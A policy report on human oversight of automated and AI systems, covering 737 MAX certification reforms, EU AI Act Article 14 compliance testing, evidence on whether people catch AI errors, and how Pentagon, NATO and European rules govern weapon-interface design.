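Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX for 20 months (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). In November 2020, the FAA approved design and pilot training changes that let US airlines fly it again.

The investigators had asked for better evidence about how pilots respond to failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to validate how long they assume pilots take to recognize and react to each failure, given all its effects on the flight deck. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions. It also asked for standards for displays that help pilots see which problem to deal with first.

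In December 2020, the U.S. Congress (2020) passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that significantly change an airliner. They must assess the effects of failures on the whole aeroplane using realistic pilot response times, update the assessment when the design changes again, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. MCAS's safety documents were not consistently updated as the system grew more powerful during development, so this requirement addresses one of the main failures.

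According to Senator Cantwell's office, the law also bars the FAA from delegating certification tasks for safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until the agency has verified the human factors assumptions behind them.

The rule on response times depends partly on the FAA's discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or changed airliner unless the manufacturer has based its assumed response times on test data or another form of technical validation. But this condition applies only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review, and Congress let the FAA decide which regulations were necessary.

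Since 27 December 2022, any new type of airliner has needed an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs are exempt if their manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. Under a separate rule for the 737 MAX, starting three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, nobody may fly any MAX without additional safety enhancements that the FAA has approved.

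Other reforms took much longer. In 2001 an advisory group recommended changes to the rule on system safety. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance", and the FAA did not finish revising the rule until 2024.

### What the safety record can and cannot show

Flying on an airliner is nonetheless extremely safe. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. The panel credited FAA certification with a major part of this record.

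Crediting 25.1302 in particular for the improvement in safety would be a mistake, because the FAA adopted it only in 2013 and many airliners flying in 2019 had designs approved before that. Engines, maintenance, air traffic control, pilot training and the investigation of earlier accidents also affect the crash rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* notes that safety improved greatly over two decades, but that investigators cited automation and complexity as factors in several major accidents.

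Fatal crashes are also too rare to show what a single rule achieves. Suppose a type of airliner makes 300,000 flights a year and has the average risk of one fatal crash per 3 million flights. It has a 37% chance of going ten years without a fatal crash. If a new rule halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

A better way to judge the rule would be to look at what happens before a crash, such as how many design problems the trials with pilots reveal and how many of them the manufacturer fixes. An armed force that introduced a similar rule should collect this information from the start, because its accidents may be too few, or too secret, to learn from.

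### Do people catch the errors of AI systems?

Research gives little reason to assume that people who work with AI will reliably correct its errors. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies, which found that, on average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought gains when the task was to create something, but losses when it was to make a decision.

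The review also found that adding a person tended to help when the AI was worse than the person, and to hurt when the AI was better. Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern.

A hypothetical bank uses software to approve or reject loans. The software is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a loan officer working alone is right in 70. The officer reviews the software's decisions and reverses 20 of them, correcting six of its ten errors but overturning 14 correct decisions. That leaves 82 correct decisions, more than the officer alone would make but fewer than the software alone would.

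Now suppose the software is right in only 60 cases. If the officer is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, they will reverse 24 of its 40 errors and about nine of its 60 correct answers. This gives about 75 correct decisions, more than either would get right alone. With better software, an officer of the same skill has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reverse by mistake.

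Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to worse results. That is possible, but average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks, and some errors do far more damage than others. If each of the six errors the officer caught would have cost a family its home, and each of the 14 unnecessary reversals only delayed a loan by a day, the review was worthwhile. An average across many tasks also cannot show how well people catch a rare and dangerous failure. The studies of pilots come closer to testing this, and their results were not encouraging either.

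The review also does not show that the AI should work alone. It compares human-AI teams with whichever of the two does better alone, and an organisation may not know in advance which one that is.

### Checklists and experiments

Oversight quality depends so much on the task that an assessor cannot infer it from the presence of a human. The Boeing 737 MAX had trim switches, cutout switches and a written procedure, so it would have met a checklist requirement that pilots be able to intervene.

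*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how assessors could check compliance with Article 14. In the table below, the middle column is based on the sort of checklist the paper describes, and the right-hand column gives examples of what an experiment could measure instead.

| Requirement in Article 14 | Checklist | Experiment |
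| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's limits | The overseer has completed training | How well the overseer predicts which cases the system will get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The overseer has received a warning about it | How often the overseer accepts wrong outputs that they would have rejected without the system |
| Override the output | The interface has an override function | The share of wrong outputs overridden, and of correct ones |
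| Stop the system | There is a stop button | Whether and how quickly the overseer presses it when several alarms sound at once |

A checklist is cheap and makes it clear whether a company complies, but the company may tick every box without reducing any risk. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding requirements, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

Experiments provide direct evidence, but they are expensive and require people who know how to run and interpret them, such as psychologists. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that an overseer catches at least 90% of errors. Even if the overseer never misses one, the trial has to contain 29 errors. If the system makes one error in every 100 outputs, the overseer must review about 2,900 outputs, which takes more than 48 hours at a minute each.

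Planting extra errors would shorten the trial, but an overseer who finds a mistake on every third screen will soon become unusually alert. The assessor must also count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues point out that someone who supervises an autonomous vehicle may need to stay alert for hours, while someone who oversees hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear whether a company has to repeat the experiment whenever it updates the model or changes its staff. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to score the overseer against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

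They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have done for the MAX. It would be safer to decide by the severity of the possible harm and require an experiment wherever the overseer is the last safeguard against serious harm.

Current proposals still rely heavily on paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of verifying them, which are either "controls", which check processes and safeguards, or "tests", which measure how a system performs. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One of these confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures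 whether the operator would do so when necessary.

Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and an assessor could add tests to it. But the list shows how easily oversight can go untested when other safety measures are tested.

### Does a human check shift the blame?

If nobody tests whether overseers can do the job, they may serve mainly to take the blame. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, made a similar argument about governments in 2022. He argued that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). He also argued that these policies make the algorithms look legitimate, although there was no empirical evidence that requiring oversight improved outcomes.

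Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point out that the law can encourage it. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The UK's data protection authority insists that human input must be "meaningful", but few suppliers explain how they achieve this.

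Aviation had a similar habit of blaming accidents on "pilot error". After the MAX crashes, the NTSB cited the general view among experts that designers should limit the consequences of any human error, rather than concluding that the pilots had the right switches and failed to use them properly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and recommended that manufacturers remove hazards through design and rely on the pilot as little as possible.

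Green's criticism is persuasive where an organisation names an overseer and never checks what that person can do. It is less persuasive as an objection to human oversight in general, because testing can prevent that failure. If a trial shows that overseers miss half of the dangerous errors, the provider can no longer present them as an adequate safeguard and has to improve the interface, reduce the workload, add a technical limit or withdraw the product. The results would also help a court decide whether an overseer was careless or had been given an impossible task.

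This reply has its own weakness, because somebody has to insist on the test and be willing to act on a bad result. Boeing and the FAA both had the means to run a realistic trial of MCAS. For some tasks, testing may also show that no one can oversee the system well enough, and the human should then no longer count as a safeguard.

### What nobody knows yet

The AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027, so there are no inspections, fines or court cases by which to judge Article 14. No one yet knows whether authorities will accept a checklist, what share of errors an overseer may miss, or how many providers will leave the difficult part to their customers. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

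Other countries may provide some evidence sooner. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in automated decisions, though their rules are less specific than the EU's.

Little is also known about what overseers do at work. Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people who check AI decisions, asking how often they override the system, and to observe some of them on the job. If nobody measures before December 2027 how many errors overseers catch, it will be very hard to tell afterwards whether Article 14 made a difference.

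## What do military rules already require of weapon interfaces?

The Pentagon first issued a rule on weapon interfaces in 2012, as part of Directive 3000.09, more than a decade before the EU had a rule on human oversight. It replaced the directive in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

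Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The requirement can be met without an operator in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that it is enough for someone to judge the circumstances and choose to use the weapon, which may then act on its own.

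### Three duties for the interface

The directive is more specific about the interface than about judgment. So that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets, the interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform;
- provide transparent feedback on the system's status;
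- provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) listed the same three duties more briefly. It required "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback and omitted the division of actions between operator and system. The later addition of that division addresses the mistake that led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers made them fire.

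The 2023 version of the directive also requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. Scharre (2023), in an annotated copy, links this change to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers, so the operator might never see the explanation.

Under the directive, an interface is readable if trained operators can understand it, so its quality depends partly on how well they are trained. If an army cuts training after the weapon enters service, as the US Army did with Patriot, an interface that was once good enough may become inadequate even if the screen hasn't changed. To guard against this, the directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained and to review the training periodically.

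### How the wording compares with Article 14

The table sets the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act beside the closest wording in the directive.

| Article 14(4): the overseer can | Closest requirement in Directive 3000.09 | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | An understandable interface, feedback on status, and training on capabilities and limitations | An express duty to help the operator spot anomalies on the screen |
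| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None | The whole provision |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Technologies and data that relevant personnel can explain | A guarantee that the operator is one of them |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Operators select the targets of semi-autonomous weapons, and can terminate the engagements of "operator-supervised" autonomous ones | A general power to set the output aside |
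| (e) Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | The safe state |

The most obvious gap is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The directive's definition of a failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a reviewer could count excessive trust as a cause of failure, but the directive doesn't instruct the reviewer to look for it. It does mention bias in another sense, when it repeats the Pentagon's ethical principle that AI should not be unfairly skewed.

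The directive's lack of a safe-state requirement is harder to call a defect, because an air-defence battery may not have a safe state. The directive instead requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. This puts part of the stopping mechanism in the weapon itself, which matters if the operator has lost contact with it.

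An autonomous weapon does not have to be operator-supervised. If it is, the operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a kind of time limit, based on the damage rather than on how quickly a person can react.

In other respects the directive goes further than Article 14. It requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Its list of harms is also better suited to military use, and includes "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive adds that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging a target. A military counterpart to Article 14 would need definitions like these, which the Pentagon has already written.

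### Tests and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests during development and under operational conditions, including an analysis of behaviour the designers did not anticipate. When the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states". A new state may need its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole weapon.

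Commanders in the field must now use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and operator training. An improvised combination like Patriot's, of automatic mode with launchers on standby, would arguably breach that duty if nobody had tested it, but in the middle of a war someone would still have to notice the breach.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first decision and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

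Before development, the officials verify that the design can support human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they verify that its interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. A separate item on their list repeats the three interface duties almost word for word.

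This resembles certification of an airliner, but the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, so they are less independent than a regulator whose department has no use for the product. They are, however, independent of the manufacturer's design team, and only federal employees and serving military personnel may sit on the working group that supports them. That avoids the conflict of interest that arose when the FAA delegated approvals to Boeing's employees.

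### Which systems escape

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend a staffed installation or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided they engage equipment rather than people. Patriot appears to meet these conditions when it defends a base against ballistic missiles. The interface duties still apply, but the three officials do not have to verify that Patriot meets them.

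The exemption makes practical sense because navies and air-defence units have used such systems for decades. But long use is not a good reason to assume the interface is safe, since Patriot's friendly-fire accidents happened in this kind of defence.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so Maven seems to fall outside it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that finds possible targets, alerts operators to them or ranks them, but it describes these as functions of a weapon. A separate system that proposes targets for another unit's aircraft is hard to fit into that definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

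The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and the checklist, but the interface duties in the policy still apply. A weapon could therefore enter service without the three officials verifying that it has the understandable screen it is legally required to have.

Congress has made waivers somewhat more visible. A law summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, explain the reasons and state how long it should last. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon must also report changes to the directive and, every year until 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

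### What Congress may change

The Pentagon last updated the directive in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to update it again. The committee's version of the annual defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's policies to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. This would close the gap around Maven by covering software that develops targets, chooses weapons for them and recommends engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change".

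The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would put the existing review into law. Liang reports that it would also require ways for operators to supervise weapons and intervene, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. These requirements are closer to Article 14 than anything in the directive's interface clause is. The records would be especially useful because investigators could use them to check what an operator had been shown.

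The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's interface clause requires an understandable design and a clear ability to activate and deactivate functions, but it leaves out feedback on system status, which shows how easily protections can change when legislators turn a policy into a statute. The monitoring data in the committee's list may make up for this omission.

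The bill's exemptions are also broader. The directive exempts defensive systems such as Patriot only from the senior review. The bill would exempt operator-supervised systems that intercept fast or massed attacks from its general policy, and therefore from the interface clause, which applies only to systems that the policy covers. The bill also extends the review to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include target-nomination software, but it exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so a software company could argue that its product is exempt.

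The bill's definition of the appropriate level of human judgment is not very helpful. It sets one level for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail and another for those that pose a moderate to high risk. These are levels of danger, and they don't tell a designer how much a person should know or decide.

Approvals would expire after three years, which is a clear improvement. The directive requires a new review only if a weapon changes substantially, for example in its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures. With an expiry date, reviewers would have to review the weapon again even if every update had been small.

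None of this was law by the autumn. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that an attempt to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, when it received 50 of the 60 votes needed, with 46 against. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add safeguards.

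### The engineering standards underneath

The directive requires an understandable interface but doesn't specify details such as the size of the letters. MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's design standard for human engineering, covers those details. The console with small amber letters that nobody can read at noon would have failed its legibility requirements. The standard also covers the loudness of alarms, the force needed to move a control, the range of body sizes a workstation must fit, and how long a computer may take to respond to its user.

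Military standards already require readable screens, so the military does not need civilian rules for that. Its standards also have the colour problem that arose with aviation alerts. MIL-STD-1472 uses red for faults and emergencies and yellow for marginal conditions, while MIL-STD-2525, the standard for map symbols, uses red for hostile forces and yellow for unknown ones.

MIL-STD-46855 covers how to design for people. The contractor analyses the mission, divides functions between people and machines, and breaks the human functions into tasks. For critical tasks, it examines what information the operator needs, how much time is available and how heavy the workload will be. Representative users then try the equipment. If something goes wrong in a test, specialists work out whether the equipment failed, a person made a mistake, or the equipment and the person were badly matched.

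This process resembles how an aircraft manufacturer plans its evidence under section 25.1302. A contractor that followed it properly would probably have asked whether a Patriot officer can verify a track in ten seconds. The main difference is that the military customer judges the answer, rather than an outside authority.

MIL-STD-882E, on system safety, is the only one of these standards that the directive names. Under it, engineers list the hazards, grade the severity and probability of each, and reduce the risk. The standard covers *unintentional* death, injury and damage, so engineers can treat a strike on a misidentified civilian as a mishap without treating every successful strike as one.

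It also ranks the remedies from best to worst: removing the hazard through design, other design changes, safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. By this ranking, relying on Patriot's tactical director to remember the mode was among the weakest safeguards available.

The standard's treatment of software is more worrying for target nomination. It requires the most scrutiny when software controls something dangerous and nobody can intervene in time, and less when the software only informs an operator's decision. When a wrong identification could kill civilians, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code of software that fires by itself. If the software only proposes the target, a programme office could plausibly classify it as software that influences a decision, and engineers could then analyse only its requirements and architecture.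 Both kinds of software would still need thorough safety tests.

This is reasonable if the operator reliably catches the software's mistakes, but an operator who approves almost everything provides little check, and the software has still received less scrutiny. This may be the most useful place in the American rules to account for automation bias, because evidence about the operator would then determine how carefully engineers examine the code.

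### Who is bound, and who can waive

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon and its components but does not directly bind the companies that build weapons. A military standard binds a company when the company's contract requires compliance. The programme office that writes the contract can normally tailor the standard, for example by leaving out clauses on cockpit seats when it buys a tablet computer. It could also leave out clauses that would be expensive to meet.

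The directive requires the armed services to use MIL-STD-882E for weapons with autonomous functions. The standard still allows them to accept remaining risks. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, while the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept a high one. The directive does not name MIL-STD-1472 or MIL-STD-46855, so whether a particular console had to meet either depends on its contract, which the public usually cannot read.

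Britain has a similar division. The Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It directs the ministry's own staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It covers AI across the ministry, including software that is not part of a weapon, so a British target-nomination system would not fall outside the rules as Maven does. JSP 936 puts five ethical principles from 2022 into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations apply them.

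These principles are about as general as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A separate standard on human factors integration, Def Stan 00-251, covers the details of the interface. A supplier has to follow it if the contract requires it, and the project team can tailor it. The British approach to human factors considers staffing and training together with equipment design and safety. That suits problems such as Patriot's, which involved both the equipment and the crews' training.

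Military aircraft have their own airworthiness codes, some derived from civil ones, but these military codes do not cover a Patriot van or a Maven workstation.

### Europe's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries work together, examines how civilian standards apply to military AI in its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). A working group of officials, researchers and arms manufacturers wrote the paper as "food for thought", so no ministry or company has to follow it.

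A European Defence Agency annex lists 56 standards, all of them civilian. They include ISO/IEC 42001, TS 8200 and the planned guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, along with standards for cars and railway signalling. The annex omits the military standards MIL-STD-1472, MIL-STD-882 and Def Stan 00-251. It has several entries on explaining AI and assessing its risks, but no general standard for designing displays and controls. A manufacturer that relied on it alone might find guidance on data quality but not on making text legible.

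The working group evidently didn't think the civilian standards were sufficient as they stood. The white paper recommends a plan for managing AI standards for defence and a separate framework for managing the risks of military AI, and it distinguishes between civilian and military operating conditions.

Its human-factors requirements are easiest to understand from a case study in another annex. The European Defence Agency describes an operator who flies a small armed drone towards enemy armoured vehicles. The drone can complete its attack autonomously if jamming cuts the radio link, but its software can't distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones because both sides use similar equipment. While the drone is over her own troops, she must be certain the autonomous mode is off.

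The interface makes her confirm both the autonomous mode and the target. She sees the vehicles moving fast and raising dust, which might confuse the software, but the interface doesn't estimate the drone's chance of hitting the right one. She confirms, and the video cuts out several hundred metres from the vehicle. She has to rely on a teammate watching through another drone to learn that the attack succeeded.

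The case study draws several requirements from this. Operators should know which level of autonomy is active, what they must do when that level changes, and when they can take back control. They need an explanation suited to the task, such as an estimate of how well the drone can track this target in these conditions, but not so much detail that it distracts them. They should trust the system no more and no less than its reliability warrants.

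Training should cover how the drone behaves when something goes wrong, such as whether it will look for the same vehicle again or choose another if it loses sight of its target. This behavior may change after a software update, so operators have to keep learning. Because nobody can abort the attack once the link is lost, commanders must set rules and recovery actions in advance, which the case study calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach.

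These requirements are more useful to an interface designer than most of the 56 standards. They are also more specific than Directive 3000.09, whose "transparent feedback on system status" could be satisfied by a small label reading AUTO. But they do not include a test. For example, the case study recommends giving the operator an estimate of success without specifying how accurate it should be or how to check that she understands it.

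### The legal layer

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, before a new weapon enters service, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo legal reviews that cover all applicable law, especially the law of war.

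A lawyer could consider the interface in an Article 36 review. If a weapon is lawful only when its operator can distinguish a tank from a bus, a screen on which the two look alike is legally relevant. But Article 36 sets no standards for screens and does not require states to publish their reviews. The Coons-Reed bill would also let a senior official waive an updated legal review during a conflict, when a weapon's software and uses may change fastest.

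The EU regulation on the European Defence Fund bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the regulation does not define it. The rule still allows funding for defensive countermeasures, and it does not cover weapons that attack only equipment. A company could comply without meeting any particular requirement for a display.

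Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument and to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, set for November 2026. A protocol adopted there would enter into force only six months after twenty states had consented to it. For now, any legal duty to build a good weapon interface comes from national rules and contracts.

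### No pass mark for the operator

Directive 3000.09 requires someone to have demonstrated that the interface allows appropriate judgment, but it sets no minimum number of crews, maximum reaction time or acceptable rate of missed errors. If eight out of ten crews trying a new air-defence console noticed an unexpected change of mode in time, officials could not tell from the directive whether that was good enough.

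The directive provides for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but these apply to "the performance of autonomy", meaning the machine's performance rather than the operator's. Individual programmes may set targets for their operators in test plans, but these plans are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon passed because its operators did well or because the targets were low.

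Directive 3000.09 sets no pass mark for operator errors, and the FAA sets none for crew errors, but civil aviation's practice of agreeing on the evidence in advance could help. Unlike aviation rules, the directive also sets no minimum crew, and it does not limit how many targets one person may have to assess in an hour.

Some of the missing evidence could come from the central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses that the Senate committee's bill would create. Such a record might reveal a confusing screen before it caused a death. The bill would also make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

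## Which civilian provisions could carry over to weapon interfaces?

Armed forces already borrow civilian safety rules, especially for aircraft. The closest precedent for a weapon interface is NATO's airworthiness code for large military drones, because it covers the crew's control station as well as the aircraft.

### A civil code for military drones

NATO's *STANAG 4671* applies to fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other aircraft. It adapts CS-23, the European civil code for small aeroplanes, paragraph by paragraph. It keeps the provisions that suit a drone, marks the rest "not applicable", and adds chapters on the radio link and the control station.

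The code's rule on intervention, for example, requires that the crew be able to step in at any time during the flight to keep the drone under safe control. It lists exceptions, such as a total loss of the radio link, the first moments of a launch, and the end of a landing, when it is too late to climb away safely. A rule for weapons could likewise keep a civilian principle and list the moments when nobody can apply it.

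NATO left several subjects out of the code, including weapons release, deliberate interference with the radio link, and crew training. It also left out "non-deterministic flight", in which the route is not fixed in advance or the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. The detailed requirements of the current version, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), still exclude weapons release and non-deterministic flight, according to GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of technical standards. DASA, Australia's military aviation safety regulator, attributes the code's limits partly to its civil origins and warns that a force must fully understand the operating context before applying the code.

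An armed drone can still get a certificate under the code if its weapon functions, when inactive, are robustly separated from the rest of the system. NATO expects national authorities to approve the weapons separately. The certificate therefore shows that the crew can see which flight mode is active, but not that they can see what a missile is about to hit.

Military airworthiness handbooks draw on civil rules more loosely. The Pentagon's MIL-HDBK-516 lists criteria for judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly and cites the matching civil regulations beside many of them. European defence ministries have a similar handbook, EMACC. A citation helps an engineer find a tested civil method, but the programme chooses which criteria apply to its aircraft.

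### A civilian checklist for a combat aircraft

Engineers at Airbus tried a more direct transfer for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European programme meant to link a new fighter with drones and other forces. They used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission with civilian products in mind. An early version of the list had 131 questions under seven headings. The FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* presented the work in April 2021.

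*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, describes eight uses of AI in the Future Combat Air System. The team tried out ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, on one of them, the detection and identification of targets. They found about 90% of ALTAI's questions on transparency and accountability fully applicable. They left the chapter on human oversight and four others for later, and did not settle whether ALTAI needed changes for defence.

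The 90% figure is encouraging, but it shows only that the questions made sense for a targeting system. "Can you explain the system's decision?" makes sense even for a classifier that nobody can explain. The trial also skipped the chapter closest to Article 14 of the AI Act. Airbus did take explanation further by hiring Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator with the help of former fighter pilots, according to the institute's *Explainable AI* (2021).

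These precedents do not cover the moment when an operator decides whether to attack. Eight civilian provisions seem best suited to fill that gap. Each rests on assumptions about time, environment and user that may not hold in combat. Override, stop controls and second-person checks depend so much on the time available that they need to be discussed separately.

### A declared purpose and a list of tasks

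The flight-deck rule, section 25.1302, requires equipment to be assessed against a precise intended function. A supplier could declare that its software "flags possible armoured vehicles in daylight drone video for a trained reviewer to confirm or reject", but a promise to "speed up targeting" would be too vague.

The supplier would also list the operator's tasks and decisions, as in aviation. The military version should add the time available for each task and any untested uses, such as night video or people on foot.

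The civilian rule assumes that a manufacturer can foresee these tasks. That is reasonable for airline flying, but soldiers find new uses for their equipment. A commander who urgently needs to find mortar crews at night may well try software designed to find vehicles in daylight. Critics could fairly say that the list of tasks will soon be out of date, or that it will stop units from adapting.

The list could simply warn the commander that the unit was about to rely on something untested, and a senior officer could then accept the risk. Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing, which is difficult if they do not know what the testers covered. NATO requires drone control stations to display, in clear view, the kinds of operation the aircraft is limited to, and a targeting screen could do the same.

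### Visible modes and predictable behaviour

A requirement to display the system's current mode is the easiest provision to transfer, and NATO already has much of it in place. Under STANAG 4671, the control station must show which mode of control is active and tell the crew about any abnormal or emergency mode, including when the system switches modes by itself.

A weapon interface should also show what will happen if the operator does nothing, and what each command would do in the current mode. A Patriot display might read: "Automatic mode. Missiles will fire if launchers are made ready." A military version of this provision would have to drop the FAA's exemption for automatic systems.

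The assumptions behind the rule hold up well in combat. An operator under fire needs to know the mode at least as much as an airline pilot does, and reading a label takes very little time. The rule is harder to apply to software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, which NATO excluded. An army may even want a weapon to be unpredictable, so that the enemy cannot anticipate its route.

But the operator does not have to predict every move the weapon makes. The rule could require the supplier to state, and the screen to show, what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, and until when. A supplier's failure to guarantee even those limits would be a problem with the weapon rather than the rule.

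### Alerts ranked by urgency

Aviation ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act. NATO's drone code adopts aviation's colours, red for warnings and amber for cautions, but lets the certifying authority approve other colours. This is useful for air defence, where red and yellow already mark hostile and unknown tracks.

A military rule should therefore keep the ranking of alerts but not mandate the colours. It could require each level to have its own sound, shape and position, and it should require tests in realistic noise. NATO already requires manufacturers to demonstrate that drone crews wearing headsets will hear every aural warning.

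The number of alerts is a harder problem. The aviation categories work best when a few things go wrong at once, and even then the 737 MAX crews were overwhelmed. In a mass attack, 30 incoming missiles may all deserve a red warning, so the categories wouldn't help the operator choose among them. The military version needs a second ranking within the top category, for example by time to impact and likely target. Its designers would have to test that ranking with many alerts at once, because a mistake could direct the operator's attention to the wrong missile.

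### Catching mistakes before release

Section 25.1302 requires equipment to help pilots notice and recover from mistakes. A weapons equivalent would have to focus on the period before release, since some munitions cannot be recalled. It could require the interface to reveal a wrong target, location or mode while the operator can still correct it, and to show after release whether the operator can still abort and for how long.

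The FAA excludes errors that result from violence or threats of violence. A weapons rule could also exclude sabotage, but not mistakes made under attack, because fear and haste are normal for weapon operators.

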